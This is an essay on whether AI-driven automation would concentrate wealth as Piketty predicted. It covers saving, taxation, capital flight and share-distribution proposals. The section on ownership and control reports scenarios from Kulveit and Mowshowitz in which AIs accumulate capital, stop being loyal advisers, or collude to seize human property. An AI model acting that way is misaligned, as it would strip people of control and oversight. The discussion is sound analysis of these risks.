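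In a fast-growing economy, small differences in saving rates can lead to very large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 25% a year on them. One reinvests 80% of this income, so its fortune grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and the other reinvests 72%, which gives 18%. The first family is about 7 times as rich as the second after a century and 55 times as rich after two, when it owns 98% of their combined wealth. If the thriftier family had started out poorer, the same would happen later. People who persistently save more than others eventually become the rich, so the argument doesn't depend on the rich being thrifty at the start.

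Even the second family's fortune, however, grows about 66-million-fold in the first century alone. Thompson asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they can satisfy everyone's material desires. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a similar view in *Dos Capital*, a long reply to the essay. He says he would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth and no aging, even if other people owned galaxies, though he worries that the very rich could turn wealth into political power. He reports that Patel disagrees, and thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone could live on $10 million a year. The dispute is about whether concentration would be bad, not whether it would happen. Abundance also doesn't reach everyone automatically, because the quarter of Americans who own nothing have no wealth to grow and would depend on wages or on what others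 gave them.

Differences in returns could widen the gap further. A large part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand rapidly, mostly by taking customers from established ones. While these firms are private, only founders, early employees and large investors can own them directly. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing importance of secret technology and other intangible assets, which are hard for outsiders to value and lose value if the firm publishes the details. The trend could also reinforce itself, because if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would gain little by going public to reach everyone else's savings.

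AI could reverse this trend by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings. Trammell now leans that way. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, he said that, excluding the tiniest US companies, private firms account for well under 20% of total market value, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. He guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole market. If so, fortunes would diverge mainly because people differ in how much they save and how much risk they take, and probably more slowly than the essay implies.

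### Why fortunes might last

Easier investing would also help old fortunes survive. Patel thinks the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything today partly because their ancestors couldn't buy an index fund. A very small part of the economy of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created since, and families who didn't invest in it fell behind, a risk that heirs avoid if they own a share of every company.

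New companies also redistribute wealth, because some of each new fortune goes to founders and early employees who weren't already rich. Once AI systems start and run companies, the entrepreneurs are themselves capital, so the fortune goes to the AI systems' owners.

Most people today acquire capital by saving part of their wages. By the time they retire, that capital is raising the productivity and wages of the next generation, which can then save in turn. If nearly all income came from capital, young people could save little from wages and would start with only what someone gave them. Trammell and Patel conclude that parents would have to hand over wealth long before they died. Otherwise, especially if people lived much longer, someone could be orders of magnitude richer in the last two or three decades of life than in all the years before.

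The same problem arises between countries. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because imported equipment and methods make their many workers much more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this advantage disappears when capital can replace labor. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Oil is already attracting data centers to the Gulf states, but natural resources earn too little of world income to close the gap, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa.

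Imas is more hopeful about some poor countries. On the podcast, he noted that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and suggested that countries might also skip a stage of development with AI. Trammell advised starting to buy shares in the world economy now, through a sovereign wealth fund or subsidies to citizens, because even small savings would buy a lot once returns were high. This could end poverty in a country without narrowing its gap with rich countries, whose larger holdings would be growing just as fast.

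The remaining threat to a fortune is heirs who spend it. In an automated economy they could almost never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to restrict what their heirs can spend. Family trusts can already prevent descendants from spending an inheritance quickly, and it may be easier to commit an AI system than a person to a fixed policy. Foundations that spend slowly would also keep getting richer. US law requires most of them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would still grow by about 25%.

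Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate wealth forever. Industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and many built libraries. If people tire of what machines make, the return on capital falls and the rich have less reason to reinvest. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough for wealth to concentrate. Trammell replied that such people already exist, and that they haven't taken over the economy because they died and their children or foundations spent the money.

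### Who would end up with the most

Attitudes to risk matter as well as saving. The Kelly rule sets the share of wealth to risk on each gamble so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. (Formally, it maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.) For a bet that pays back twice the stake 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which gives typical growth of about 2% a round. Someone who stakes only 5% typically grows their wealth by less than 1% a round, and someone who stakes half typically loses about 3% a round, even though each bet is favorable on average.

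If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, the probability that people who roughly follow this rule will own almost everything approaches 1 over time. If the rich have access to better investments, the winners come only from those who were richest at the start. Talent for investing would stop mattering, because anyone with the same budget could hire equally good AI advisers. Large families wouldn't help either, since each child would inherit less. Trammell and Patel point out that people who aren't already rich can only hope to catch up by taking much bigger risks, which will probably ruin them.

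### Whether people would still own the capital

The argument assumes that property rights survive and that people still hold them. Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable yet remain subject to human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If they kept control, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably as goods became abundant.

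Jan Kulveit made a related objection in a comment under the essay. He and several colleagues have argued that people could gradually lose their influence as machines replace them throughout society, and in the comment he says he expects AIs to end up with the capital and the human share to fall to roughly zero. He relies on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), in which Beren doubts that people would stay in charge of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all of it at the start. In Kulveit's summary, rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AIs are better than people at predicting which kinds will be profitable, so people can't just buy a share of everything.

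The essay contains a partial answer to this, since its investors also use the best AI advisers. An owner doesn't need to understand the new economy if a loyal AI does. But the advisers have to stay loyal while managing nearly all the world's wealth, and the essay gives no argument that they would.

People could also lose control of capital without any AI betraying them. Kulveit describes a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AIs in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and lets it reinvest everything it earns. The foundation does what its founder asked, but no living person receives its income or can redirect it. It closely resembles the slow-spending foundations that Trammell and Patel themselves expect to grow. Patel raised a similar possibility on the podcast six months later, suggesting that competition would favor the AIs or AI-run firms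 that pursued growth most strongly.

Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the essay's premises, but only if several unstated ones also hold. People have to remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their decisions, and others have to respect their property however large it becomes. He thinks AIs would need property rights of their own to do business, and that with those rights they would end up with most of the capital, because the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. AIs might also agree to seize what people still owned while respecting each other's property, as dominant groups have often done to wealthy but powerless ones.

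In a later post, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit makes the point about economics in general. A property right is often just a row in a database, and it means something only while a state can and will enforce it. Taking property for granted in a model therefore also means assuming a great deal about who governs. He gives the essay's central assumptions about a 1 in 100 chance of holding, but provides no calculation.

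The essay states one of these conditions openly when it says that the shocks that destroy fortunes could disappear "if AI is used to lock in a more stable world". Trammell and Patel also say they make no claim about when such AI will arrive and aim "just to explore what follows" from Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth. That is a fair defense of the reasoning, which Mowshowitz doesn't dispute. But the subtitle's claim that Piketty is "probably right about the future" is a forecast, and it can be right only if people keep control of the machines that manage their wealth.

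## Taxing and redistributing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for larger fortunes, would be "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Piketty proposed the same remedy. Full automation would weaken the old objection that high taxes discourage people from working hard, because governments would no longer need them to. Trammell and Patel also think voters see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages. Even so, when Patel shared the essay with his readers, he wrote that the two of them saw no obvious solution.

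### Taxing consumption instead

Soon after the essay appeared, the economist Tom Holden objected that what matters is how much people consume, and that taxing consumption would do less harm to investment. If capital earns 20% a year, someone with a dollar can spend it now or save it for 30 years and spend $237. If the government takes half of each year's return, the $237 shrinks to $17, which strongly encourages spending the dollar now. A flat tax on spending takes the same fraction of the $1 and the $237, so it leaves the incentive to save unchanged. At a return of 5%, the tax on capital does much less damage, reducing the amount after 30 years from $4.32 to $2.10.

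In January 2026 Trammell and Patel qualified their position, agreeing that when capital drives growth, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone would not distort saving. They also agreed that taxing consumption could equalize after-tax incomes, though this would slow growth about as much as redistributing capital would. But neither policy would keep ownership widely spread. People who save more or earn higher returns would still pull ahead, until a few people owned nearly everything. To prevent this, the government would have to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes over time.

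They have two other reasons to prefer taxing capital. The rich could postpone their spending until a government lowered the consumption tax. And if a few people own all the machines, they may also hold most of the power, however little they spend on themselves. These qualifications greatly narrow the original claim. A government has to redistribute capital somehow if it wants to keep ownership spread out, but it has other options if it cares only about living standards.

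The best tax may also change as automation proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose relying mainly on consumption taxes when labor no longer matters much to the economy, and mainly on capital taxes later, when the economy centers on artificial general intelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so a consumption tax would fall on people and spare any AIs that owned capital.

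### Slower growth and capital flight

When machines build machines, a tax that discourages investment lowers the long-run growth rate. The economy described earlier grows by 10% a year when owners reinvest 30% of output. If a tax leads them to reinvest only 20%, growth falls to 5%, and after a century the economy is about a hundredth of the size it would have been. Today, lower saving makes a country poorer but has little effect on its long-run growth rate, which depends on labor-saving technology.

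Owners can also move their capital abroad. Factories rarely move, but owners can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has one unit of capital in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and sends all new investment to the other country. If capital earns a return r and the investor reinvests all of it, the total after t years is 2e^(rt). The high-tax country still has 1 unit, so the other has the rest. The ratio reaches two to one when

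2e^(rt) − 1 = 2, or t = ln(1.5)/r

That takes about 8 years at a return of 5%, and about 5 months at 100%. This calculation ignores the taxes themselves. If machines also wear out at a rate δ, the time falls to ln(1.5)/(r + δ). AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, so even at a return of 5% after depreciation, the ratio reaches two to one in 14 months.

If owners no longer needed skilled workers nearby, they could build robot factories almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. International agreement would therefore matter more than it does now and would probably be harder to enforce. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American account holders. Such threats work because tax havens have small economies, but a haven that attracted most of the world's new machines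 might soon outgrow the countries threatening it. Trammell and Patel's main hope is that AI will make it easier to detect and punish countries that break an agreement.

Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight, because governments can restrict it and major powers can impose their will on small countries. He thinks the harder questions are whether those in power would want to redistribute and whether they would accept much slower growth. He is probably right about small havens, but his argument doesn't apply if the haven is a major power.

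### Other ways to limit inequality

Inheritance taxes might discourage saving less than taxes on the living, because people on average care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every child. But they also expect people to live longer and foundations to keep growing, and an inheritance tax doesn't apply to wealth held by living people or foundations. Mowshowitz doubts that the very rich would die at all in such a world.

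Land and other natural resources are easier to tax, since owners can't move them abroad or produce less of them. But the government can't collect more than these resources earn, because nobody would want to own them at a loss. Those earnings are about 5% of income, not counting the high value of urban land. If the government divided that 5% equally and a tiny group received everything else, the Gini coefficient for income would still be about 0.95. In a rich enough economy, however, 5% could pay for a very comfortable life for everyone. Mowshowitz supports the tax for that reason, while agreeing that it wouldn't solve inequality.

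Governments could also help small investors earn the same returns as large ones. They could let banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, or make it cheaper for private firms to sell shares to the public. These policies would address unequal returns, but the wealth of families that save more would still grow faster.

Governments could address unequal saving directly by extending the minimum spending rule for US foundations to rich individuals. This would in effect be a 100% tax on saving above some limit. The rich might respond by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research, and Mowshowitz expects enormous waste from people trying to use up their money. The poor might need a maximum spending rule instead, so that they didn't use up the assets they and their children would have to live on.

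Finally, the state could own all the capital and pay everyone an income from it. AI entrepreneurs could still compete and respond to prices, so this need not mean central planning. State ownership would also capture any economies of scale in investing. But it would put all economic power in one institution, and Trammell and Patel see spreading that power as the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy.

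### Whether workers would pay the tax

A tax on capital may hurt the workers it is supposed to help. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that savers want a certain return after tax and invest less if they don't get it. Capital becomes scarcer until its return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. Even a worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because owners could still spend their money instead of investing it.

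The effect can be large when capital easily replaces labor, as it does in the economy Y = (√K + √L)². Let L be 1, and suppose owners invest until capital earns 110% a decade, or about 11% a year. They stop when K is 100, where the wage is 11. Suppose the government then takes about 8% of what capital earns. To keep 110% after tax, owners need 120% before tax, so they let the capital stock shrink to 25, and the wage falls to 6. The tax raises 2.5, and even if workers receive all of it, they end up with 8.5 instead of 11. Income is still divided more equally than before, because workers' share of it, including the transfer, rises from 9% to 24%.

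Much of the disagreement arises because Albrecht is concerned with the first result and Trammell and Patel with the second. Albrecht also sees a contradiction in their argument. In their account, inequality rises sharply because capital accumulates wherever it earns a good return. But if capital responds that strongly to returns, Albrecht argues, it will also shrink when governments tax it.

Trammell also doubts that labor's share of income will fall to zero. Unless capital and labor are perfect substitutes, that would require capital to keep growing without limit, so its return would always have to cover depreciation and people's impatience to spend. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% forever. Otherwise capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%. Scarce land or energy could stop growth in this way. Obsolescence is a weaker reason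 to expect growth to stop, because a machine becomes obsolete when a better or cheaper one appears, and the same investment then buys more than before.

Albrecht's warning about wages applies to the decades in which most people still live on their wages, however far the labor share eventually falls. Trammell and Patel's case for the tax, by contrast, concerns the period after that. Mowshowitz makes a similar point against Albrecht, asking why it matters how easily capital replaces labor once it has replaced labor completely.

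### Giving people shares

On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell suggested a different combination of policies, separating what to tax from how to distribute the money. The government could collect a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, then use the revenue to buy shares and give them to everyone. He thought this would probably be better than seizing shares in one well-known AI company.

The proposal partly overcomes the problem with consumption taxes, since people would receive capital and not just cash. But a single distribution wouldn't be enough. If a family spends all its dividends while the world's capital grows by 10% a year, its share of that capital halves about every seven years. The government would have to keep giving out shares or require people to reinvest.

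Imas compared this with a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings are low. A negative income tax helps as soon as it becomes law, but a later government can abolish it when people no longer have work to fall back on. Shares come with property rights, but they take time to pay much, and someone has to choose the companies. Patel gave the example of a government that buys Anthropic shares before an unknown robotics company takes over the market. He also worried that a wealth tax might start at 0.5% and keep rising, as the US income tax did, and that investors would anticipate the increases.

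They also discussed a "messy middle", in which AI displaces many workers without making the economy rich enough to compensate them. Trammell thought this could happen only in a narrow range of cases. Technology that could replace that many workers would probably also raise output and returns, so even small savings would soon buy a lot. He thought the range was wider for poor countries, whose people have less saved and less invested in the world economy.

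Trammell advises poor countries to buy shares in the world economy early, though he would also keep retraining workers in case powerful AI takes a long time to arrive. Patel was skeptical of retraining, since bad schools are one reason some countries are poor. Imas said the value of buying shares depends on who captures the gains from AI. Most of the benefits of electricity went to its users, while the profits from social media went to the platforms. If freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, companies everywhere can use AI, and a fund that tracks the whole market will share in the gains. If a few companies keep the gains, a country like Nigeria has to own shares in those companies to benefit. Trammell added that close competition between AI developers has a drawback, because a developer with a clear lead is freer to slow down for safety, and such a company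 could still have millions of shareholders.

Five days later, in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Anson Ho classified the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. They left aside how governments would raise the money.

| Proposal | What people receive | Their control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
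| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | The state acts as shareholder for them |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly |
| Basic capital with off switches | Their own machines | They can direct the machines or shut them down |

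Shares have an advantage over taxes when capital is mobile. A government can usually tax a factory only while it stays in the country, but a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company goes. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why governments might give people capital rather than a basic income they could use to buy shares. People might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to being able to work. Widespread ownership protects people from a few powerful owners. And the state may be able to invest, or to install off switches, more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

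Trammell and Ho don't choose between the proposals. Since December 2025, Trammell has become more open to taxing things other than capital, and is now more interested in who owns the machines than in which tax pays for them. His view of the problem has changed much less. In his 2026 essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he still expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero, and connects this with extreme inequality and concentrated influence over the future.

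### Whether democracies could still redistribute

All of these policies except philanthropy require a government that answers to people whose work it no longer needs. According to one common account, democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution because factories and cities made workers valuable and helped them organize. If people can no longer strike, they may lose their political power. Some economists would therefore steer technology so that labor remains necessary. Trammell and Patel think this is hopeless in the long run, because the higher wages rise, the more profitable it becomes to replace people.

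They argue instead that political power doesn't have to depend on being needed in production, and that a society could deliberately maintain other sources of it. They compare this to physical fitness, since people used to stay fit by working and started going to the gym when work became less physical. They don't assume that democracy would survive without such an effort.

In a comment under the essay, Jan Kulveit replied that the other sources of power would weaken as well. States depend on people to do the thinking in government and to serve in the police and army, and rulers have to worry about revolts as well as elections. Kulveit expects machines to reduce a state's dependence on people in all these respects at about the same time as labor's share of income falls. If so, the comparison with fitness fails, because people could not rely on those other sources to replace the power they lose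 as workers.

Trammell and Ho point out that every developed country already supports large groups whose labor it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. Rich people pay for courts that punish tax evasion by other rich people, and this could continue after automation. But the people who run these countries today expect to retire themselves, and their governments still depend on workers. The example therefore doesn't show that transfers would continue if nobody's labor were useful.

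Trammell and Ho understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy. Off switches would let people withdraw their machines from production, as workers withdraw their labor in a strike. The switches would help only if nobody could disable them first, and installing them in critical infrastructure would be very risky. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of sharing control over machines, but warn that the politically possible ones may at some point start to disappear.
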